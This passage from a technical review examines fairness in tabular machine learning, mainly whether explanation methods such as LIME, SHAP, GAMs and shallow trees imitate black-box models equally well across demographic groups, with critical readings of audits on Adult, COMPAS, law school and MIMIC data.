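| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

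With λ at 0.7, FairTFM halved TabPFNv2.5's demographic parity gap but lost about four points of accuracy. It had a smaller gap than the boosted trees with mitigation but was also less accurate, so neither is clearly better. The trees' AUROC is low partly because exponentiated gradient picks randomly among models.

If the 12 tasks keep their usual mix of labels, giving everyone the more common label would be right for roughly 75% of people, with no gap. FairTFM's AUROC is therefore better evidence than its accuracy that it learned something useful. The researchers report only averages, so the size of the change on Adult or COMPAS is unknown. They also did not test group-specific thresholds on TabPFNv2.5's scores, although thresholds on the most accurate model were the strongest method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

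FairTFM is pretrained only on synthetic tables, so it can't have memorised the label of anyone in Adult or COMPAS. Other pretrained tabular models, such as TabDPT, learn from real tables and could have done so. Synthetic pretraining doesn't correct flaws in the test dataset, however. FairTFM takes its context from the table under test, so on COMPAS it still learns to predict arrests instead of offences.

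## Differences in explanation quality between groups

A person who has to act on a prediction may want to know what it is based on. A logistic regression has one weight per feature, which anyone can inspect, but a neural network can have thousands of weights that mean little individually. Developers often fit an explanation model, a simple model that imitates the complex "black-box" model. The explanation model may imitate the black-box model more closely for some groups than for others.

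*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the risk with a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on features such as the hospital's name. Suppose the explanations for male patients reveal this, while those for female patients list fever and heart rate instead. Doctors will then distrust the model's predictions for men and use their own judgement, but accept its mistakes about women.

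### How the explanation models work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. In the version that Balagopalan and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Take one person's row and create 5,000 artificial rows by adding random noise to the features.
2. Run the black-box model on each artificial row to get a score.
3. Give more weight to the rows closest to the real one.
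4. Choose a limited number of features and fit a linear model to the weighted scores.

LIME's explanation is the set of weights in its linear model. That model also produces a score for the person, which an evaluator can compare with the black-box score. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the result depends on settings such as the number of artificial rows and how quickly the rows' weights fall with distance from the person. LIME creates these rows by changing each feature independently, so some describe unrealistic people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

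SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also explains single predictions. It takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the average score on Adult is 0.24 and one person's is 0.70, SHAP might attribute 0.20 of the difference to education, 0.16 to working hours and 0.10 to age. The shares of all the features always add up to the difference.

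The other two explanation models imitate the black-box model for everyone at once. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature:

θ(y) = φ₀ + φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_d(x_d),

where θ converts the prediction to a suitable scale. A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with age. In this form, a GAM can't show that age matters more in one occupation than in another. A shallow decision tree can, because it sorts people through a short series of yes-or-no questions, but it gives everyone who ends up in the same branch the same prediction. Both are trained on the black-box model's predictions instead of the labels.

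### Measuring fidelity by group

Fidelity is how closely an explanation model E reproduces the predictions of a black-box model B. For N people, it is

F = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ)),

where L compares the two predictions for person i. If L is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, F is the share of people for whom the models agree. Balagopalan and colleagues call this fidelity by accuracy. They also use AUROC, with the black-box predictions in place of the labels, and the mean error, which is the average of E(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ). None of these depends on the true label, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong.

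Two fidelity gaps measure how explanation quality differs between groups. The *maximum gap from average* is the largest value of F − F_j over all groups j, where F is the overall fidelity and F_j is the fidelity within group j. It measures how far F overstates fidelity for the worst-served group. The *mean gap between groups* is the average of |F_j − F_k| over all pairs of groups.

The maximum gap from average depends on group sizes, even when each group's fidelity stays the same. Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200, and the explanation model agrees with the black-box model for 760 people in A (95%) and 160 in B (80%). Overall fidelity is 92%, so the maximum gap from average is 12 points, while the mean gap is 15. If each group had 500 people and kept its fidelity, the mean gap would still be 15 points, but the maximum gap from average would fall to 7.5. With two groups, the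 maximum gap from average is always the mean gap multiplied by the share of the data in the group with higher fidelity.

### When an explanation misstates fairness

An auditor without access to a company's model might judge its fairness from an explanation model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove how far this can mislead. For each person, let εᵢ = E(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ) be the residual, so that E(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ) + εᵢ. Write E₁, B₁ and ε₁ for the averages in group 1, and E₀, B₀ and ε₀ for those in group 0. Averaging within each group gives E₁ = B₁ + ε₁ and E₀ = B₀ + ε₀. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

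(E₁ − E₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = ε₁ − ε₀.

For yes-or-no predictions, the difference between the signed demographic parity gaps of the explanation model and the black-box model equals the difference in mean residual between the groups. The same is true for equal opportunity gaps if the mean residuals include only people with a positive label.

In the example above, suppose the black-box model predicts positive for 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The explanation model makes 40 errors in each group. In group A, half of the errors turn a negative prediction into a positive one and half do the opposite, so the share predicted positive stays at 50%. Any change in the gap between the two groups' shares then depends on the errors in group B.

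| The 40 errors in group B | Explanation's share positive, group B | Explanation's demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All turn negative into positive | 50% | 0 |
| 20 in each direction | 30% | 20 |
| All turn positive into negative | 10% | 40 |

In every row, the black-box model's gap is 20 points, and fidelity is 95% for group A and 80% for group B. An auditor who relied on the explanation could conclude that the model has no disparity, or twice its actual disparity. Even with equal fidelity, if the explanation and the black-box model disagree for 5% of each group and the errors go in opposite directions for the two groups, the explanation's gap is off by 10 points.

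Balagopalan and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to measure fidelity gaps in general, but it supports measuring only the gap in mean error, because accuracy ignores the direction of the disagreements.

### The audit on four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues then measured these gaps on Adult, COMPAS, the law school records and MIMIC. They used 50% of each dataset to train the black-box models, 30% to train the explanation models, 10% to tune them and 10% to test both. The black-box models were a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers ran everything five times and averaged the results.

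The next table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for LIME explanations of the neural network. The last three columns are mean gaps between groups.

| Dataset and groups | Maximum accuracy gap from average | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap | Mean error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Adult, sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
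| MIMIC, sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The gaps were much smaller when LIME explained the logistic regression. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 2.4 points, on Adult. A linear model can approximate a logistic regression more easily than it can approximate a neural network.

SHAP had no gap on any dataset, because its contributions add up to the black-box score by construction. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) likewise found that SHAP reproduced a random forest's scores exactly on four health datasets, while LIME's explanations were simpler but less faithful. However, few readers want a list of 49 contributions, and developers often show only some of them. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features on MIMIC, SHAP's gap between men and women grew. So even if the full explanation has no gap, the shortened one that a doctor would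 see may have one.

The results for whole-model explanations depended on how well the explanation model matched the model it explained. A GAM can represent a logistic regression almost perfectly, and its accuracy gap between men and women on Adult was 0.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the tree. Both did worse with the neural network on the law school data, where the maximum gap from average was 13.5 points for the GAM and 11.5 for the tree.

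On MIMIC, the tree that explained the logistic regression had an AUROC gap of 8.1 points between men and women, while the logistic regression's own AUROC gap in predicting deaths was 3.6 points. An audit of the predictions alone would have missed the larger disparity. But the tree's accuracy gap was 1.2 points, because the logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients and the tree could easily match most of those predictions.

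### Whether the datasets can be compared

In the table of LIME results, the dataset with the least fair explanations depends on the measure. Explanations are least fair on the law school data by the maximum gap from average, AUROC and mean error, but on Adult by the accuracy gap between groups. Adult also has the smallest mean error gap of the four datasets. By the theorem, the gap between the sexes in LIME's average scores on Adult would differ from the neural network's by less than a point, even though the two models' yes-or-no predictions agree far more often for one sex than for the other.

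The maximum gap from average is a poor basis for comparing the datasets because their groups differ in number and size. The maximum tends to be larger over five groups than over two. A 20-point difference in fidelity between two groups of equal size gives a maximum gap of 10 points, but the gap is 19 points if the group with lower fidelity is 5% of the data. White students made up more than 80% of the students in Wightman's law school results, so the average there is close to the figure for white students alone.

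The two measures together also imply that explanations on Adult are better for women than for men. The maximum gap of 6.9 points is about a third of the mean gap of 20.6, and women are about a third of the people in Adult. If explanations were better for men, the maximum gap would be about 14 points. Accuracy on Adult follows the same pattern. The black-box model predicts a low income for most women, and an explanation model that does the same will usually agree with it.

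Balagopalan and colleagues list the group with the lowest explanation fidelity for each of the 16 combinations of dataset, black-box model and whole-model explanation. On MIMIC, this group was women in all four combinations. Across all datasets, it was the largest group in seven combinations, including three of the four on COMPAS, where Black defendants are the larger group, so a fidelity gap does not by itself mean that explanations are worse for a minority.

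Preprocessing accounts for much of the law school result. Because 95% of students pass the bar, the researchers duplicated students who failed until the two labels were equally common in the black-box models' training data. Without this step, LIME's accuracy gap for the neural network fell from 12.2 points to 2.9, while the AUROC gap for the tree rose from 5.8 points to 21.7. An author could report a small or a large disparity on the same students, depending on whether they balanced the training labels and which explanation and measure they featured.

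The uncertainty figures in the audit are also too small. The logistic regression's accuracy on COMPAS was 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.0 points over the five runs. If each run had used a new random test set of 615 people, accuracy would have varied by about 2 points. The runs therefore seem to have reused the same split, so the reported variation leaves out the effect of testing on different people.

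Sampling error matters most for the small gaps. The AUROC gap of 8.1 points on MIMIC has a reported standard deviation of 0.8. But a test set of about 2,114 stays contains only about 85 predicted deaths, or roughly 40 for each sex, so the gap's standard error is about 5 points. The gap of 20.6 points on Adult is much more reliable because it comes from about 4,900 people.

The significance tests do not help with this, because Balagopalan and colleagues test whether each gap is greater than zero over the five runs, and an absolute difference can't be negative. If all five values are above zero, as they nearly always would be, the one-sided Wilcoxon test gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03, even when explanation quality is the same across groups in the population.

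### Other kinds of explanation quality

Dai and colleagues, working at the same time, looked at more than fidelity. They used German Credit, a table of student grades and COMPAS, the last with race as the sensitive attribute. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested a third method that fits a local model, named MAPLE, and three that use gradients, meaning how quickly the score changes with each feature. Each method returns a list w(x) of feature importances for a person with features x. Let h(x) be the black-box score and x̃ the same person's features with a little random noise added. They measured:

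- *Ground truth fidelity*: the share of the five most important features in w(x) that are also among the five with the largest weights in the model. This works only for logistic regression.
- *Prediction gap fidelity*: the average of |h(x) − h(x̃)| when the noise affects every feature except the five most important. A large change suggests that the explanation left out something important.
- *Instability*: the average total difference between w(x) and w(x̃) when the noise affects all features.
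- *Inconsistency*: the average total difference between explanations of the same person from repeated runs.
- *Complexity*: the number of features with an importance above 0.01. Fewer features make a sparser explanation.

Explanation quality differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, or 18.5%. Chance alone would produce about eight significant differences at the 5% level. Of the 30, 11 were in prediction gap, 11 in complexity, five in instability, two in ground truth fidelity and one in inconsistency. On COMPAS, the difference was significant in 12 of 54 combinations.

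Dai and colleagues do not consider every such difference a fault. A model may use more features for one group, and forcing explanations to be equally short would then make some of them less accurate. Unequal stability is harder to defend, because users who see one group's explanations change for no clear reason may stop relying on the model for that group alone.

The two audits differ most on SHAP. Balagopalan and colleagues found no SHAP gap on COMPAS, while Dai and colleagues found a significant difference in prediction gap fidelity between racial groups for both the logistic regression and the neural network. The results are compatible because the audits used different measures. SHAP's contributions can add up exactly to a person's score even when the five largest omit a feature to which the score is sensitive.

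Prediction gap fidelity also has a weakness, as it can differ between groups whose explanations are equally correct. This happened on German Credit. The simplest gradient method ranks a logistic regression's features in the same order as the model's weights, so its explanations are correct for everyone. Its ground truth fidelity did not differ between men and women (p = 1.0), but its prediction gap fidelity did (p = 0.032). This is probably because noise moves a score near 0.5 more than a score near 0 or 1. In a logistic regression, a small change in a feature moves a score of 0.5 nearly three times as far as a score of 0.9. A group whose scores are closer to 0.5 will therefore seem to have worse explanations even if they are perfect. This may explain part of the SHAP result on COMPAS.

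### Audits since 2025

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports far more frequent differences. It compares explanations for men and women across five language models, six explanation methods and seven measures of quality. One of its datasets is COMPAS, with each row turned into a line of text listing details such as the defendant's number of prior offences, age range, race and sex. Across all datasets, 72.4% of the 5,040 comparisons showed significant differences.

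That figure is weak evidence about COMPAS, because 58% of the comparisons come from tasks in which the model has to identify the gender in a sentence. On COMPAS alone, 575 of 1,050 results (55%) were significant, by the reported counts. The share ranged from 69% for GPT-2 to 29% for RoBERTa-large, the largest of the five models.

Even 55% is not comparable with the 22% that Dai and colleagues found on COMPAS. Dhaini and colleagues tested the scores of individual explanations, so a small difference could reach significance with enough people. Dai and colleagues compared only five averages per group, one from each random split, so their test gives p = 0.008 only if every average for one group is higher than every average for the other. The two audits also grouped people in COMPAS by different attributes.

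Whether an audit finds a gap between groups can depend on the explanation method. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measured how much explanations changed when they added noise to a person's features or replaced some values with a baseline. They gave each explanation a stability score of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change, and compared the average scores of two groups. On a recidivism dataset, LIME's stability differed significantly between groups for both models they tested (p = 0.01 and 0.008), but SHAP's did not for either model (p = 0.96 and 0.25).

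Popoola and Sheppard cite a study of criminal sentencing, rather than COMPAS, as the source of their "recidivism" dataset. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.99 on it, whereas the models of Balagopalan and colleagues reached about 0.72 on COMPAS. The two papers' recidivism results therefore should not be pooled.

The gap between groups also depends on method and measure outside tabular data. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, which tests explanations of skin disease classifiers, found that the gap was highly sensitive to the model's design and the fidelity measure.

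Feature preparation can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on Adult when numerical features are binned. It builds on earlier work which found that binning age changes the importance SHAP assigns to features, even if the trained classifier stays the same. Two audits of Adult could therefore produce different results on explanation quality because one used exact ages and the other age bands.

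A hybrid interpretable model uses a transparent model for some cases and sends the rest to a black-box model, so some people get no simple explanation. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) measures how much the share of people sent to the black box differs between groups, in the same way as a demographic parity gap. If the transparent model handles 80% of men and 60% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points. A fidelity audit limited to the cases the transparent model handles would miss this gap, because the model is its own explanation in those cases and fidelity is perfect for both sexes.

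## What causes the differences in explanation quality, and what reduces them

Researchers have proposed several causes for fidelity gaps: unfair black-box models, features that reveal group membership, imbalanced labels, unequal group sizes, and explanation models too simple for the models they imitate. Each cause calls for a different fix. Collecting more records might help if the gap comes from small groups, but it won't help a linear explanation model match a nonlinear black box.

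### An unfair black-box model

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that the largest fidelity gaps were on the Adult and law school datasets, where they considered the black-box models least fair. COMPAS does not fit this pattern. The neural network's demographic parity gap was larger on COMPAS than on Adult (22 points versus 16), but LIME's accuracy gap between groups was much smaller (2.4 points versus 20.6).

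To test the idea, they trained fairer networks with adversarial debiasing. This cut the demographic parity gap from 14 points to 9 on the law school data and from 2 to 0.6 on MIMIC. The table gives the fidelity gaps between groups, in percentage points, before and after debiasing.

| Dataset and explanation model | Accuracy gap: before, after | AUROC gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, GAM | 7.3, 1.5 | 5.2, 1.4 |
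| Law school, tree | 7.4, 0.8 | 5.8, 7.0 |
| MIMIC, GAM | 2.2, 1.0 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| MIMIC, tree | 2.0, 1.6 | 3.0, 4.1 |

The accuracy gaps all fell, but the tree's AUROC gap grew on both datasets. In the law school comparison, the ordinary network was also trained on balanced labels, while the debiased one was not. An ordinary network trained without balancing had a tree accuracy gap of 3.9 points, so about half of the apparent improvement came from removing the balancing. The debiased network was also a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.83, and an accuracy of 92%, below the 95% from predicting that everyone passes.

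MIMIC is a cleaner test because debiasing did not make the network less accurate. But there was little unfairness to remove, and the accuracy gaps changed by about one point or less, which is roughly their standard error. The experiment shows that a fairer model can still have unequal explanations, but not how much of the original gap came from unfairness.

### Group information in the features

If the features have the same distribution in both groups, so does anything calculated from them, including whether the explanation agrees with the black-box model. Fidelity would then be equal in both groups, apart from sampling error. Fidelity gaps beyond sampling error therefore occur only when the features contain some information about group membership, as they do in all four datasets.

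Balagopalan and colleagues tried removing information about the sensitive attribute by keeping only features that had zero mutual information with it, meaning that no single feature helps to predict it. On the law school data, the models then predicted the same label for everyone, so the fidelity gaps were trivially zero. When they balanced the labels to prevent this, the gaps stayed below one point, but the network's AUROC was only 0.62 and a small tree reproduced its predictions perfectly. Removing features had both simplified the model and reduced the information it had about race, and either change could have closed the gaps.

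On MIMIC, ten features remained, and a model could barely predict sex from them (AUROC 0.54). The black-box models still predicted death with an AUROC above 0.7. Accuracy gaps shrank to 0–0.6 points, but AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for the trees.

The remaining AUROC gap is weak evidence of a disparity, because the models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, and AUROC depends on how the explanation ranks those few against everyone else. A 10% test set would have roughly 63 predicted deaths, perhaps 35 among men and 28 among women. Moving one of those women from the top of the tree's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC for women by 3.6 points but change accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The standard error of the AUROC gap is about 7 points, so a gap of 6.6 could easily arise by chance.

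### Class imbalance and group size

Balancing the black-box model's training labels changed the law school gaps considerably, but in opposite directions for different measures. When Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the training labels for both the black-box and explanation models, the law school AUROC gaps stayed about the same, at 6.7 points for the GAM and 5.8 for the tree. Uneven labels therefore can't be the whole cause. Comparing the four datasets can't isolate the effect of uneven labels either, because the dataset with the most uneven labels also has the most groups.

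Group size did not explain the differences any better. The researchers duplicated people from smaller groups until the black-box training data had equal numbers from each group. With the neural network, LIME's accuracy gap on Adult fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 points. On the law school data it fell from 12.2 to 6.7, but the tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 10.8. Duplicates add no new people, so these results do not rule out a benefit from collecting more data.

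### Simple explanations of complex models

The audit's clearest pattern was that LIME had much smaller accuracy gaps when it explained a logistic regression instead of a neural network. Dai and colleagues also conclude that disparities are more likely with complex models, but their counts are weaker evidence. They found significant differences in prediction gap fidelity in seven of 18 tests on neural networks and four of 18 on logistic regressions, a split that could easily be chance. Differences in the number of features that explanations used were about equally common for both types of model.

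LIME's settings also affect the gap in explanation quality. Balagopalan and colleagues varied how far LIME's artificial rows spread around the real one. With a very wide spread, nearly all artificial rows were so far away that they had little weight, and the explanation matched the black-box score for almost everyone. This closed the gap, but LIME is meant to describe how the model behaves for similar people, and matching the score for one person is little evidence that it does.

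The explanation method may contribute to disparities even when the training data treat the groups alike. Dhaini and colleagues trained two language models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". More than 80% of their comparisons still showed significant differences in explanation quality between male and female sentences, so they infer that explanation methods are partly responsible. But the models' task was to identify the gender, so every comparison between genders was also a comparison between labels. A method that explains one label better than the other would produce the same result.

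### Changing one property at a time

Public datasets differ in many ways at once. Law school has five racial groups, very uneven labels and features closely related to race, while MIMIC has two groups of similar size when split by sex. In a simulation, researchers can change one of these properties while holding the others fixed, and they know how the labels were generated.

Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 20,000 people, each with a group, two features and a label. They trained logistic regressions and four-layer neural networks on this data and explained the models' predictions with LIME. The table gives the largest accuracy gap between groups for the neural networks.

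| Property | What the researchers changed | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | One group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50% | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | How much of one group's range of feature values appears in training, from 20% to 100% | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | How differently a feature relates to the label in the two groups | 27.6 |
| Omitted variable | How strongly a feature missing from the model affects the label | 1.6 |

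Group size had little effect as long as the training data represented each group accurately. Under covariate shift, the gap was large only for models that used the sensitive attribute. With 20% overlap, the gap was 4.5 points for the network and 2.2 for the logistic regression, compared with less than one point for models without the attribute.

The 27.6-point gap comes from an extreme case. In the researchers' formula, one feature has a weight of 0.5 in the first group, while its weight in the second group is 0.5 under "low" concept shift (which is no shift), −0.5 under "moderate" and −1.5 under "high". Under "high" shift, a larger value of the feature makes a positive label more likely in the first group and much less likely in the second, as if longer working hours raised men's income and sharply lowered women's.

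Under high shift, the network without the sensitive attribute had the 27.6-point gap, while the network with it had a gap of 5.9 points. The feature's values also differ so much between the groups that the first network could largely infer group membership from them. It probably learned opposite rules for neighbouring values, and a straight line fits poorly where the rule changes. The logistic regressions could not learn such a change, so their gaps were below 0.6 points. They were easy to imitate but less accurate for one group than for the other, and an audit of explanations alone would have missed that difference in accuracy.

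Similar changes to Adult gave less consistent results. Including sex as a feature widened the network's gap from 6.7 points to 7.8 when the training data had equal numbers of men and women, whereas including the sensitive attribute narrowed the gap in the concept shift simulation. Omitting nationality narrowed the gap from 8.3 points to 7.0, although omitting a relevant feature had widened it in the simulation. One likely reason for these mismatches is that income was about 13 points easier to predict for women than for men in Adult, while the simulated groups were almost equally predictable. The simulation therefore shows which properties can cause a gap, but doesn't establish which of them cause the gap in Adult.

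Even the size of the gap in explanation quality between men and women on Adult is uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of 20.6 points, compared with the 6.7 to 8.3 points found here. Both teams used LIME, a neural network and the same measure, but their networks, features and numbers of artificial rows differed.

### Repairing the explanation model

Balagopalan and colleagues tested two repairs. The one for LIME, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels, which suits LIME because its artificial rows have no recorded race or sex:

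1. Fit LIME's linear model as usual.
2. Find the artificial rows where its yes-or-no prediction differs from the black-box model's.
3. Multiply the weights of those rows and fit the linear model again.

With neural networks, the method reduced the AUROC gap on Adult, the law school data and MIMIC, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. The method did not help on COMPAS, but the gap there was already only 0.7 points, so this result is weak evidence against it.

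To balance the training data for tree explanations, the researchers duplicated records of people from smaller groups. This gave no general improvement, and on MIMIC it substantially widened the gap for the tree that explained the logistic regression. Balancing is meant for cases where smaller groups have worse explanations, but on COMPAS the larger group was usually worse off. A shallow tree also has few branches, so using more of them to imitate the model for one group leaves fewer for the other.

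The same audit points to a simpler repair, which is to use a model that needs no imitation. The logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the neural network on three of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.901 | 0.908 |
| Law school | 0.888 | 0.829 |
| MIMIC | 0.806 | 0.784 |
| COMPAS | 0.725 | 0.718 |

Using the logistic regression directly leaves no fidelity gap. Better networks might justify their complexity, particularly on MIMIC's hourly measurements, but the networks in this audit mostly did not.

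### Newer methods

Some methods now try to make explanations fairer while training the black-box model. Popoola and Sheppard use an evolutionary search to choose a neural network's learning rate, training time and decision threshold, balancing AUROC, demographic parity and equal stability of explanations. But reweighing, which ignores explanations, had an equally small stability gap on German Credit (0.01) and smaller gaps than the search on two datasets of student grades. Reweighing was used with a logistic regression, and this simpler model may explain its small stability gaps. On German Credit, the demographic parity gap was 24 points with reweighing and 12 with the search.

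The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes another method, GCIG, which penalises differences between groups in how much each feature contributes to predictions for people with the same label. For a linear model, the penalty is

Σⱼ wⱼ² (b₁ⱼ − b₀ⱼ)²,

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j, and b₁ⱼ and b₀ⱼ are its averages in the two groups among people with that label. The penalty shrinks the weights of features that differ most between groups, so it works like a gradual version of the feature-removal test. It could have the same cost on the law school data, where removing those features left little to predict from.

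Language models add another step at which explanations can become unequal. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used five language models to turn SHAP values into written explanations for people who had received unfavourable predictions. They selected 100 people from each of four datasets, including the law school records. For each person, they disclosed the sensitive attributes to the language model, withheld them, or changed one attribute and nothing else. This let them separate the attribute's effect from that of the other features.

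The two kinds of difference had different causes. Smaller language models sometimes described a favourable feature as a reason for rejection, and did so more often for groups in which certain feature values were common. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group differences in how often they made this error. Withholding the attributes did not solve the problem for the smaller models.

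The other differences came mainly from the attribute itself. In the law school narratives, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the 38% to 10%. Narratives were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room for the explanation. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was disclosed and 28.0% when it was withheld. Withholding race largely fixed this problem, and a more accurate language model fixed the earlier one.

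### Effects on decisions

A fidelity gap matters in practice only if it changes what people decide. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, together with an explanation that may be good or poor. They assumed the following chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
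| Prediction correct | 92.8% | 90% |
| Prediction incorrect | 65.0% | 68% |

The first column comes from a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which people used LIME to judge the sentiment of beer reviews. The researchers chose the second column themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation makes people trust a prediction less, whether or not it is correct. They kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the fidelity gap between men and women, who pass the bar at similar rates. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy.

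That result follows directly from the assumptions. If the model is correct for a share a of applicants and a share f of explanations are good, the officer's accuracy is

a(0.90 + 0.0281f) + (1 − a)(0.68 − 0.0303f).

With a model that is right 95% of the time, raising f from 70% to 100% improves the officer's accuracy by about 0.8 points. For 30,000 applicants of one sex, that is about 230 decisions, in line with the researchers' estimate of over 200 among 60,000 applicants. But since average fidelity is fixed, the gap mainly moves errors from one sex to the other. Whether better explanations help also depends on a guess about how often the officer decides correctly when the prediction is correct but the explanation is poor. If that figure were 93% instead of 90%, better explanations would make the officer less accurate. In every case, the officer is right about 91% of the time and would do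 better by following the model.

The researchers acknowledge these limits and call for studies with real users. A direct test would show people explanations with a known fidelity gap and compare their decisions about each group, but none seems to exist yet. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests with no AI, with AI predictions alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, did not make people more accurate than the other forms of AI help. People relied on the AI more when its confidence was high. The study did not compare decisions between groups of applicants, but it gives a reason to doubt that closing a fidelity gap would by itself make decisions fairer.
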